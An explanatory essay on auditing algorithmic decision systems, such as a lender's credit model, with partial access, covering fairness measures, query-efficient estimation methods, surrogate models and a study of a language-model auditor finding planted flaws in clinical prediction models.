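# Assessing the Risks of an Algorithm Without Reproducing Every Detail of It

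## What it means to assess a system without reproducing it

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against stated criteria, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Some developers audit their own systems. Regulators, hired firms, journalists and academics audit others' systems, and they rarely have full access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the usual reasons: companies guard trade secrets, wider access creates privacy and security risks, and auditors have limited money and expertise. In most audits, the auditor therefore observes some facts about a system and infers the rest.

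Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to decide loan applications. The model turns each applicant's answers on a form into a score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. A regulator has to find out whether the model discriminates against women, but the code is secret.

Courts already deal with secret scoring models. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the resulting ruling on what the firm had to explain to the customer. The firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which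 then weighs the competing rights. The judges added that merely handing over the algorithm would not be an adequate explanation. The ruling concerned one person's right to understand one decision, but the last point also applies to the regulator, who could have all of the lender's code and still not know whether the lender discriminates.

The regulator first needs to choose a property, the one fact about the system that the audit is to establish. "Discrimination" covers at least two properties, unequal treatment of like applicants and unequal outcomes between groups. Suppose the model approves 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners, whatever their sex, and 70% of the men who apply are high earners but only 40% of the women. The lender then approves 68% of men and 56% of women. An auditor would find a gap of 12 percentage points in outcomes but no unequal treatment of like applicants.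 Which of these matters depends on the law, which can change. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it no longer uses "disparate impact", the analysis of unequal outcomes, to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Two civic groups sued over the agency's changes in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

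### Three things one might reproduce

"Reproducing every detail" of the lender's system could mean copying the model, its training or the setting in which the lender uses it. People treat these as the same thing, but an audit can do without one while depending heavily on another.

Copying the model means obtaining its code and weights (the numbers it learned in training), or using its answers to build another model that gives each application the same score as the original. With a copy, the regulator could run any test at any time, but would still have to decide which applications are worth running.

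Copying the training means training a model again with the same data and procedure. This can help explain where a fault came from, but it is a poor guide to what the lender's model does today. As Cen and Alur point out, the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same is true of a training procedure. A regulator who retrained the model from the lender's files with a different random starting point might audit a model that nobody uses.

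The setting is everything around the model: who applies, where the cut-off lies, and whether a loan officer may overrule the score. Even a perfect copy of the model omits all of this. If loan officers overrule rejections more often for men than for women, the lender discriminates even if the model treats both equally. Auditors of hiring software have faced the same problem in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify whether such an audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

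The lack of a copy matters more for some properties than for others. The model alone determines whether the score changes when only the applicant's sex changes. The 12-point gap depends on both the model and the people who apply. Testing the model cannot show whether the lender knew of the gap and ignored it, because that is a fact about the lender.

### Risk depends on the inputs as well as the model

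The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity; the wording is in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Engineers commonly multiply the two, as in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which concerns the testing of AI systems against the environments they are meant to work in. So risk is how often a harm occurs times how bad it is. For the lender, with x standing for a kind of application:

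risk = the sum, over every x, of P(x) × F(x) × S(x)

P(x) is the share of applications that are of kind x. F(x) is the share of those that the model gets harmfully wrong, which is either 1 or 0 when x is a single exact application. S(x) is the severity of the harm. Without S(x), the sum is the probability of failure, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines as a count of incorrect responses weighted by how often each input occurs.

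Only F is a property of the model. P, the input distribution, is how often each kind of input occurs, and it comes from the world. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy employees and 10% of creditworthy self-employed people. At a branch where one creditworthy applicant in twenty is self-employed, it wrongly refuses 1.45% of creditworthy applicants overall. If the lender then starts taking applications through an app for freelance workers, and half the creditworthy applicants are self-employed, the figure rises to 5.5%. The risk has nearly quadrupled, though the model's weights are the same. Severity can also change without any change to the model, since being wrongly refused a phone contract harms a person much less than being wrongly refused a mortgage.

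Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its "operational profile", and they treat reliability as relative to it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this point to criticize the common practice of reporting a model's accuracy on a test set, since the test set may not resemble the inputs the model receives after release. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds that users may disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, the lender may count only unpaid loans, while the regulator counts unfair refusals.

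A good sample of the lender's real decisions can give a regulator a fair estimate of the model's risk without a copy of the model, provided that somebody can tell which decisions were wrong. Even a perfect copy gives the wrong risk if it is tested on the wrong mix of applicants. The regulator also has to calculate the risk separately for men and for women, because the overall risk can be low even when nearly all the harm falls on one group.

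### Four kinds of access

What the regulator can learn depends on the access the lender grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, and more recent work such as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still sorts an auditor's evidence in a similar way.

With black-box access, the regulator can only send queries (single inputs, here invented loan applications) and see the outputs. It could send pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or in something that tends to go with sex, such as a first name or a career break. It could also test kinds of applicants who have never applied. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. The regulator would learn what the system does with these applications but very little about why. If the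 lender runs a fraud filter before the model, the regulator cannot tell which of the two produced a refusal.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score behind each decision, which makes unequal treatment easier to detect. Suppose a system deducts three points out of a hundred if the applicant is a woman. From approvals and refusals alone, the regulator would notice this only for applicants within three points of the cut-off. With the scores, the regulator would see the difference in every pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

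White-box access means being able to train the model further and to see its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The regulator could use the gradients to search for the applicants whose sex most affects the output, instead of guessing. It could also check whether an applicant's sex can be recovered from the activations even though the application form doesn't include it. If no method can recover it, that is decent evidence that the model does not act on it. Casper and colleagues make a parallel argument about chatbots that might tailor their answers to a user's politics. The regulator doesn't need its own copy of the model for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they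 like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Outside-the-box access covers how the lender built and uses the system, including training data, code, documents and internal test results. The regulator might find that the training data contain few loans to women, or that the lender ran its own bias test and shelved the result. This access also covers records of who applies, where the regulator would look for the input distribution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate, so a regulator could have all of the lender's files without being able to query the model.

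EU law grants access in roughly that order, starting with the files. Leaseurope, a trade federation of leasing companies, explains that the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The obligations for listed systems apply from December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The national financial supervisor is normally the authority in charge for lenders under EU financial services law. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives such authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires it. They get the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

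Papers use these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, "grey-box" refers to the logs, prompts and configuration held by a company that runs another firm's model. Researchers also dispute whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit, and a list of what the auditor received is more useful in that debate than a label.

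### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Suppose the regulator submits two applications that are identical except for sex, and the man gets the loan but the woman does not. This one pair shows that the model's output can depend on sex, and further tests cannot change that (if the system has a random element, the regulator should repeat the pair a few times). Now suppose the regulator submits a thousand such pairs, and the two answers match in every pair. It has learned that the model treats the man and the woman alike in those thousand pairs, but it can't conclude anything about the next pair without an assumption that connects the pairs it tested to the ones it did not.

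In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra stated as a general rule that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at 2^14 a second it would take about 30,000 years to try them all. A loan form with twenty questions and ten possible answers to each allows even more combinations, 10^20, and a regulator sending a million applications a second would need about three million years to test them. Casper and colleagues make the same point about AI, that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box without additional assumptions.

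Dijkstra's remedy was to use the mechanism's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, the others must work too. The programmer Hillel Wayne describes the method in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the program is right for one member of a class, it is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each class. If the lender's code shows that the model receives income only as one of five bands, then five applications, one per band, cover every possible income with the other answers held fixed. Because the code has this structure, the thousand pairs are now also evidence about applications that nobody sent.

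A statistical assessment instead assumes that the tested applications are independent random draws from those the lender receives, and that someone can reliably tell a wrong decision from a right one. The failure rate in the test then estimates the failure rate in use, with a calculable margin of error. This supports a claim about how often the model fails, but not a claim that it never fails. Some faults are themselves rates, such as a 12-point gap in approvals. No single applicant can prove or refute such a gap, so the regulator needs the sampling assumption even to show that the gap exists beyond the cases examined.

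Even with full access to the code, an assessment still depends on assumptions. Wayne stresses that a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which may be incomplete or rest on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. The lender's specification might forbid the use of sex but omit any rule about career breaks. The lender might also run different code from the code the regulator studied.

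Every method of partial assessment relies on an assumption of this sort about the inputs nobody tried or the parts nobody saw. The assumption may be that next year's applicants will resemble this year's, or that a simplified model goes wrong where the original does. Auditors do not always write it down, so readers have to look for it and ask what would make it false. The thousand matching pairs, for instance, are evidence about real applicants only if the lender's system handles the regulator's invented applicants the same way. A lender that had identified the regulator's account could send that account's queries to a different model, and all thousand pairs would still match.

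## Measuring one property through queries

A regulator can estimate one property of a model without learning the whole model. Suppose the lender answers every query honestly, and the regulator wants to know how much more often the model approves men than women. A few thousand applications are enough to estimate the gap, whether the model has twenty weights or a billion. Similarly, a pollster can estimate the vote in a country of 80 million from a few thousand interviews, because the size of the country hardly affects the error.

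Demographic parity holds when two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Auditors measure departures from it by the gap between the rates:

gap = P(approved, if the applicant is a man) − P(approved, if the applicant is a woman)

For the lender, the gap is 68% minus 56%, or 12 percentage points. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a small gap as a stricter version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender approves women at 82% of the rate for men, so it would pass this rule if the rule covered loans, despite the 12-point gap.

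### The cost of a random sample

The simplest method is to draw men at random from the lender's applicants, submit their applications, record the share approved, and then do the same for women. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a share is likely to be from the true rate. For n independent draws and an error of size t,

P(error of t or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

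The formula does not depend on any detail of the model. The regulator can estimate the gap to within 0.05 by estimating each group's rate to within 0.025. If the regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of missing that margin for men and another 2.5% for women, the overall confidence is at least 95%. This requires n = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²), or about 3,500 applications per group. If the model approves 2,380 of 3,500 men and 1,960 of 3,500 women, the regulator can report a gap of 12 points, plus or minus 5 points.

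This figure is conservative. Applying the inequality to the difference between the rates, instead of to each rate separately, reduces it to about 1,500 per group. With either method, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, because t is squared in the inequality. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many queries.

### Which properties queries can settle

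Sampling works here because the gap depends only on the model's outputs and on who applies. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a property as testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must also get the same score for that property. If a property is not testable, two models can answer every possible query identically and still differ in the property, so no number of queries can determine it.

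The approval gap is testable through queries once the auditor has fixed the mix of applicants, but the developer's intentions are not. One lender might ask about career breaks to exclude mothers, and another because the answers predicted repayment, and the two could end up with identical models. The source of the training data isn't testable either, since a model trained on stolen bank records can give the same outputs as one trained with customers' consent. Queries sometimes turn up a clue, as when a chatbot recites a private document, but the absence of such clues proves little. The regulator needs outside-the-box access to establish facts like these.

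Yadav and colleagues work mainly on feature sensitivity, which corresponds to unequal treatment of like applicants. It is the share of pairs, identical except for one answer, that receive different decisions. Yadav and colleagues prove that it is testable and show how many random pairs an auditor needs to check to detect it. If at least 1% of pairs receive different decisions, about 300 random pairs will include at least one of them with 95% probability. This takes far fewer queries than measuring the gap, because the auditor only has to find one example.

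The auditor can need even fewer queries if the lender returns more than a decision. Suppose the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose also that each refusal comes with a "counterfactual explanation", the most similar application that would have received the opposite decision. This application changes each answer in proportion to its weight. If the answer about career breaks is unchanged, its weight must be zero, so one query is enough. This requires the lender to give the true nearest application, even if no real person would submit it. Other explanations can be much less useful. An "anchor" describes a region of applications around the submitted one that all receive the same decision, and in the worst case it gives the auditor no information beyond the decision.

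### Rebuilding the model, or part of it

An auditor could instead rebuild the model and measure the copy. This requires a model class, a set of candidates that the auditor believes contains the real model, such as all linear models with twenty inputs. The auditor finds an application for which the remaining candidates predict different decisions, submits it, and discards every candidate whose prediction differs from the real model's decision. After enough rounds, the remaining candidates are nearly alike, and the auditor can calculate the approval gap of any one of them.

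This approach gives the auditor something close to a copy of the model, which can then be tested without further queries. But the number of queries needed to build it now depends on how complicated the model might be. The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, d, of the class of possible models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For linear models, d is roughly the number of input features. For neural networks, it grows with the number of weights, and rebuilding one this way would take an enormous number of queries.

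Much of that effort is wasted if the auditor only wants the gap, because many different models have the same gap. Yan and Zhang's method therefore stops earlier. After each answer, it finds the largest and smallest gap among the surviving candidates. Once these differ by no more than 2ε, it reports the midpoint, which must be within ε of the true gap. For example, if every surviving candidate has a gap between 8 and 16 points, the auditor can report 12 points, give or take 4, without knowing which candidate is the lender's model. The range also limits how far the lender could later change the gap without contradicting its recorded answers. Choosing the best query at each step is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical randomised version that needs more queries, by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of candidates.

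Linear models show most clearly how many queries an auditor can avoid by knowing the model class. Yan and Zhang analyse the case where each group's inputs follow a bell curve that the auditor already knows. For each input, the auditor holds the others at their average and tries two opposite extreme values. If the decisions differ, it repeatedly halves the interval between those values until it finds where the decision flips. From these flipping points it can calculate the share of each group that the model approves. By their formula, the auditor of a model with 20 inputs needs at most about 1,100 queries to estimate the gap between these shares to within 0.05, compared with about 3,000 for random sampling. With 1,000 inputs the maximum rises to about 82,000, and random sampling needs far fewer queries.

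Even the saving at 20 inputs may be hard to obtain in practice, because some of those queries describe applicants tens of thousands of standard deviations from the average, and most real application forms would reject such values.

Yan and Zhang show that no method in this setting can use far fewer queries than the better of the two, which needs on the order of d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller. More generally, they prove that for any class with a large enough VC dimension, there is some model and some mix of applicants for which every method needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, however it chooses them. This is because a very flexible model's decisions about the applicants already tested may imply nothing about its decisions on the others. For a large neural network about which the auditor knows nothing else, random sampling therefore gives close to the best available guarantee.

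Their experiments used logistic regression, a kind of linear model, on two data sets. One was COMPAS, a set of US defendants' records often used in research on predicting reoffending, and the other held school students' results. With between 20 and 120 queries, their method always left the narrowest range of possible gaps. The results were less clear for the average error of the estimate. One of the two methods that choose their queries generally beat random sampling, but which of the two did better varied with the number of queries.

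### Learning only what the property needs

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, do without a model class. Suppose every question on the loan form has a yes or no answer, coded as +1 or −1. Any model that approves or refuses is then a weighted sum of simple patterns, one for each set of questions. The pattern for a set is the product of its answers, so the pattern for "owns a home" and "has a job" is +1 when the two answers match and −1 when they differ. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and they measure how closely the decision follows each pattern. (When some answers are more common than others, or go together, the patterns need adjusting, but the principle is the same.)

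Twenty questions give about a million patterns, but the squares of the weights always add up to 1, so only a few weights can be large. The Active Fourier Auditor finds these with a search method from 1989. The search starts with all the patterns in one bucket, splits them into those that involve the first question and those that don't, and uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each half. It throws away any bucket whose total is below a threshold and splits the others by the next question, until each remaining bucket holds a single pattern. With a threshold of 0.05, at most 20 buckets can survive any round.

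The auditor then calculates the property from the remaining weights. If every combination of answers were equally common among applicants, the approval gap would equal the weight of the pattern containing only the applicant's sex. For real applicants, the auditor has to solve a quadratic equation that also involves the overall approval rate, the share of applicants in each group and the weights of other patterns that include sex.

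In theory, the number of queries saved depends on the property. Ajarra and colleagues derive the number needed for robustness (here, how often small random changes to an application change the decision) and for a similar measure of how alike the model treats similar people. For both, the number grows with 1/ε, times a factor that depends on which weights the search keeps. For the approval gap, it grows with 1/ε², as it does for random sampling.

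In the experiments, the method estimated the gap more accurately than these bounds suggest. With logistic regression, its average error was 0.006 on COMPAS, against 0.077 for random sampling, and 0.030 on the student data, against 0.132. On a third data set, about drug use, its error was 0.220, against 0.254. Errors of 22 points or more would make both methods useless for detecting a gap like the lender's, so the method's advantage on the other two data sets may not carry over to a new one.

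### Bias probes

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026), the auditor submits two applications together, one from a man and one from a woman, and the lender returns only the difference between the decisions. The answer is +1 if the model approves the man and refuses the woman, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The two applicants don't have to resemble each other. With more than two groups, a query contains one applicant from each, and the lender returns the difference for every pair.

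The average answer equals the gap in approval rates. With approval rates of 68% and 56% and pairs drawn at random, about 30% of answers are +1 and 18% are −1, which again gives 12 points. Ajarra and Basu prove that the way the auditor pairs the applicants doesn't affect the average, as long as the men are typical of male applicants and the women of female applicants. The auditor also loses no precision, because averaging the differences over 1,500 independent pairs gives the same estimate as observing all 3,000 decisions separately.

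Their algorithm also tries to learn the "bias probe", a function that predicts the answer for any pair. It starts with every probe that the model class allows, draws pairs at random, and submits only those for which the remaining probes predict different answers. After each query, it discards the probes that were wrong. The auditor can use the finished probe to see where the gap is widest, for example at which incomes. On COMPAS, where the groups were Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants, the measured disparities were larger for non-Caucasian people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn against treating such profiles as evidence that a feature caused the disparity.

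The number of queries needed to learn a probe depends on its star number, which measures how many checks an auditor may need to confirm that one candidate is right. Suppose one candidate is the baseline and, for each of a hundred inputs, some rival candidate differs from the baseline on that input but matches it on the other ninety-nine. If the baseline is correct, the auditor has to query all hundred inputs, because each answer rules out only one of these rivals. The star number is the size of the largest such set of inputs. For straight lines in a plane it is infinite, since a line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others, however many points there are.

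For probes, the inputs are pairs of applicants. Let s be the star number, ε the share of pairs on which the learned probe may be wrong, and D a measure of complexity similar to the VC dimension. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor may need on the order of the smaller of s and 1/(2ε) queries. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs at most about the smaller of s and D/ε. Both bounds are for learning the whole probe. An auditor who only wants the gap can average over random pairs and ignore the star number.

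In tests on COMPAS, the student data and a German credit data set, the algorithm generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than either random sampling or rebuilding, except that rebuilding could reach an error of almost zero when the real model was on the auditor's list of candidates. On COMPAS with a linear model, the algorithm's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. That difference is too small to matter to a regulator. It matters more whether the lender reveals less of its model.

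### Can an auditor measure the gap without learning the model?

Ajarra and Basu argue that learning a probe can be strictly easier than rebuilding the model. In their example, the inputs are points in a plane, the models are lines through one fixed point, and every applicant has a single permitted partner. They show that the star number of the probes is 3, and give the star number of the lines as infinite. But the infinite figure applies to lines that can lie anywhere in the plane. A line that can only turn about a fixed point passes over the applicants in a set order, so it can reverse one decision without changing any others only for the applicants nearest to it. The star number of these lines is therefore also small, and the example does not establish that the probe is easier to learn.

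A model that approves everybody and a model that refuses everybody both return 0 for every pair, so the auditor can measure the gap exactly but will never find out which of the two models the lender has.

In less extreme cases the protection is only partial. The auditor can infer from an answer of +1 that the man was approved and the woman refused, and from −1 the reverse. At the lender's approval rates, 48% of random pairs would reveal both decisions. Ajarra and Basu report that their method exposed far less about the model than rebuilding did, but they measured this partly by counting the individual decisions the auditor received directly, which leaves out decisions the auditor can work out.

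Ajarra and Basu also prove that the following problem is NP-complete: given a finite list of candidate models, a list of permitted pairs and a limit of B queries, decide whether some set of at most B pairs would tell all the candidates apart. A proposed set of pairs is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

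The proof translates a known hard problem into this one. In the known problem, a doctor wants the smallest set of medical tests that can tell apart every disease on a list. The proof creates a candidate model for each disease and a pair of applicants for each test. Every model approves the first applicant in a pair. It refuses the second if the test would be positive for its disease, and approves the second otherwise. The difference between the two decisions is then 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. A small set of pairs that identifies the model is therefore also a small set of tests that identifies the disease, so anyone who could always find such a set of pairs quickly could also find the set of tests quickly.

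This protection is limited because the theorem concerns the worst case and the choice of a small set of queries, and a thief may be content with a larger set. Choosing a small set of ordinary queries is just as hard as choosing a small set of bias probes, because in the same construction the decision about the second applicant alone reveals the test result. Yet people do copy models through ordinary queries. A lender that wants to keep its model secret should rely more on limiting the number of queries and the detail of each answer.

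### Where the estimate goes wrong

All of these methods can precisely measure the gap for the wrong population. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the input distribution, and random sampling needs applicants who are typical of the lender's own. Suppose the regulator has no access to the lender's files and draws applicants from a national survey instead. The model approves 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners. In the survey, 60% of men and 50% of women are high earners, but among the lender's real applicants the figures are 70% and 40%. The regulator would find approval rates of 64% for men and 60% for women, a gap of 4 points instead of 12. Sending more queries would only make the regulator more confident in the 4-point figure. The margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality accounts for chance in the draw but not for a biased source of applicants.

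Small groups are hard to measure even when the source is right. The regulator needs 3,500 applications from each group, so it would have to look through about 350,000 to find enough from a group that makes up 1% of applicants. Rebuilding the model doesn't avoid this problem. Ajarra and colleagues prove that the error in the gap can be as large as the copy's overall error rate divided by the smaller group's share of applicants. If a copy is wrong about only 1% of applicants, but all of its mistakes fall on a group that makes up 5% of applicants, it is wrong about a fifth of that group, and the estimated gap could be off by 20 percentage points.

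Two large groups can also have similar approval rates even when the model treats a smaller group within one of them very differently. Suppose women over 60 make up 5% of female applicants, and the model approves them 30 points less often than other people. If it approves the remaining women 1.6 points more often than men, the overall gap between women and men is almost zero. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would take about 3.6 million queries, at 3,500 for each of the 1,024 combinations. In practice the regulator has to decide beforehand which groups to examine, or search for suspicious gaps and then test them on fresh applications.

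Some harms do not appear in any single output, or in an average of them. If ten lenders license the same model, a person whom it wrongly refuses may be unable to borrow anywhere. With ten different models, that person would probably find a loan, even though each lender's error rate and approval gap could be the same. Harm can also build up over time, as when people who are refused credit cannot show that they repay, and so look riskier the next time they apply. With a chatbot, a user might split a dangerous request into a dozen questions that are each harmless to answer. An auditor can deal with this last case by treating a whole conversation as one query, although there are vastly more possible conversations than questions. For the other two, the auditor would have to study the other lenders and what happens to applicants after the decision, neither of which can be learned by querying one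 lender's model.

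## Rebuilding a simpler version of the model

An auditor who uses queries to measure one property of a model has to choose that property beforehand. A regulator testing for a gap between men and women will not notice that the lender's model also penalises people who have recently moved house. To look for faults like this, an auditor can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the audited one, and examine the surrogate instead.

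Testing alone can never prove that such an imitation is complete. In 1956 Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input moves the machine to another state and produces an output. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from it. Suppose the regulator sends a million applications to the lender's system and records every answer. A larger machine with a built-in counter could give the same million answers and then refuse every woman who applied afterwards. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that observations can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. People can still build useful models of a machine from what they observe, as Fields notes, but they can't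 know that those models are complete.

The auditor can, however, learn everything about the machine's behaviour if they know that it has at most n states and can reset it to its starting state at will. By a standard result, if two such machines ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference, so it is enough to try every sequence of that length. For a machine with two buttons and at most ten states, this means 524,288 sequences of 19 presses. With twenty states, it means about 550 billion sequences of 39 presses. The auditor has to get the maximum from outside the experiment, for example from the machine's design documents.

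An auditor who uses a surrogate makes a more modest claim, that the two models give similar outputs over a stated range of inputs.

### How an auditor makes a surrogate

Suppose the lender returns a score from 0 to 100 with each decision. The regulator chooses a set of applications, submits them and records the scores. It then fits a simple model that predicts the score from the answers on the form. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) gives linear models, decision trees and decision rules as examples of models that people can interpret.

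Next, the regulator measures how well the surrogate agrees with the original on applications that it did not use for the fitting. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the disagreement as

D = the average of (surrogate's output − original's output)²

over a chosen distribution of inputs. Researchers often convert this into R², which is 1 − D/V, where V is the variance of the original's outputs. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the average score for everybody. Both measures depend on the chosen inputs, so a surrogate that fits well for employees may fit badly for pensioners. They also reveal nothing about whether the original is right. A perfect surrogate of a bad model makes all the same mistakes.

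The regulator can now look for faults in the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate deducts six points for a career break. The lender's model may not do this, because the surrogate's deduction may reflect something that often accompanies career breaks, such as part-time work. To check, the regulator takes some real applications, changes only the answer about career breaks, and submits both versions to the lender. If the score drops by about six points, the fault is in the lender's model too.

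*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that surrogates matching the original model more closely are often more complicated, and so harder to understand. An auditor can get around this by fitting a local surrogate, which covers only a small range of inputs, such as self-employed applicants under 30. Even a linear model can be accurate over a small enough range. But the auditor has to choose which ranges to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

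### A test with planted flaws

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this procedure on models into which they had built known faults. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Some models predicted death within six months and others predicted death or dependency at six months, all from 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, a set of gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs.

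Liu and Yang kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, giving 32 models. The models' outputs were log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the bad outcome. In eight copies, they subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of a subgroup, such as women who had lost part of their field of vision, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. In another eight, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk. In the last eight, they added a jump at an arbitrary point, such as an extra 1.0 for everyone over 69.

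The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and request predictions for any patients it invented, but it could not see the models' weights or files. Liu and Yang asked it for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, but did not tell it that they had planted anything. It audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

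The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate that an analyst might fit. The mean was lowest for the neural networks, at 0.941. The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the simpler surrogate. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand such a surrogate at a glance, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes a surrogate useful to a human reader.

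GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest of the reversed effects, which made a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) lower the predicted risk of death. The model with this flaw was a logistic regression, the type that the surrogates matched best, with a mean R² of 0.995. Even if a surrogate copies a reversed effect perfectly, the auditor still has to recognise that it is reversed.

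A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24. The script had an advantage, because they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the prompt had also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds to report. The study therefore doesn't show how well either would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described in advance, and finding such flaws is the main reason to use a general-purpose auditor.

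GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the audited models, and 655 of them (60%) failed the check they had set before the runs. They had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, most problems had to show up in the model's average behaviour with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a risk from 50% to 56%. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by cause:

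| What the check showed | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Absent on average, but true for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all of the 412 were small steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps by design. Their median size was 0.15, which would change a risk of 50% to 54%. GPT-6 Astra described them correctly, but few doctors would care about them. The 164 reports in the last row are more worrying, because an auditor who passed them on would accuse a developer of faults that the check could not find.

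When a model had a planted flaw, that flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the program could not find the first listed problem in the model. An auditor who does not know whether a model is flawed therefore has to check even the first item. Liu and Yang suggest having a program run this check before a person reads the list.

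Access to the weights made little difference. When GPT-6 Astra audited the two clean neural networks, the mean R² was 0.951 with the weights available and 0.947 with queries alone. Liu and Yang found much the same in an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which used simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights. An auditor can thoroughly explore a network with only 25 inputs through queries, so the result may not carry over to language models.

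A faithful surrogate also copies any noise the original model has learned. GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Anyone who used the surrogates as a source of medical knowledge would mostly have learned things that aren't true of patients.

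### COMPAS

Liu and Yang could query their models freely and knew the right answers. Outsiders who study COMPAS, the risk score given to the defendants whose records were used in the fairness experiments above, have had neither advantage. US courts and jails use the score to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, now part of equivant, does not publish the calculation, so researchers have had to fit surrogates to scores that real defendants had already received.

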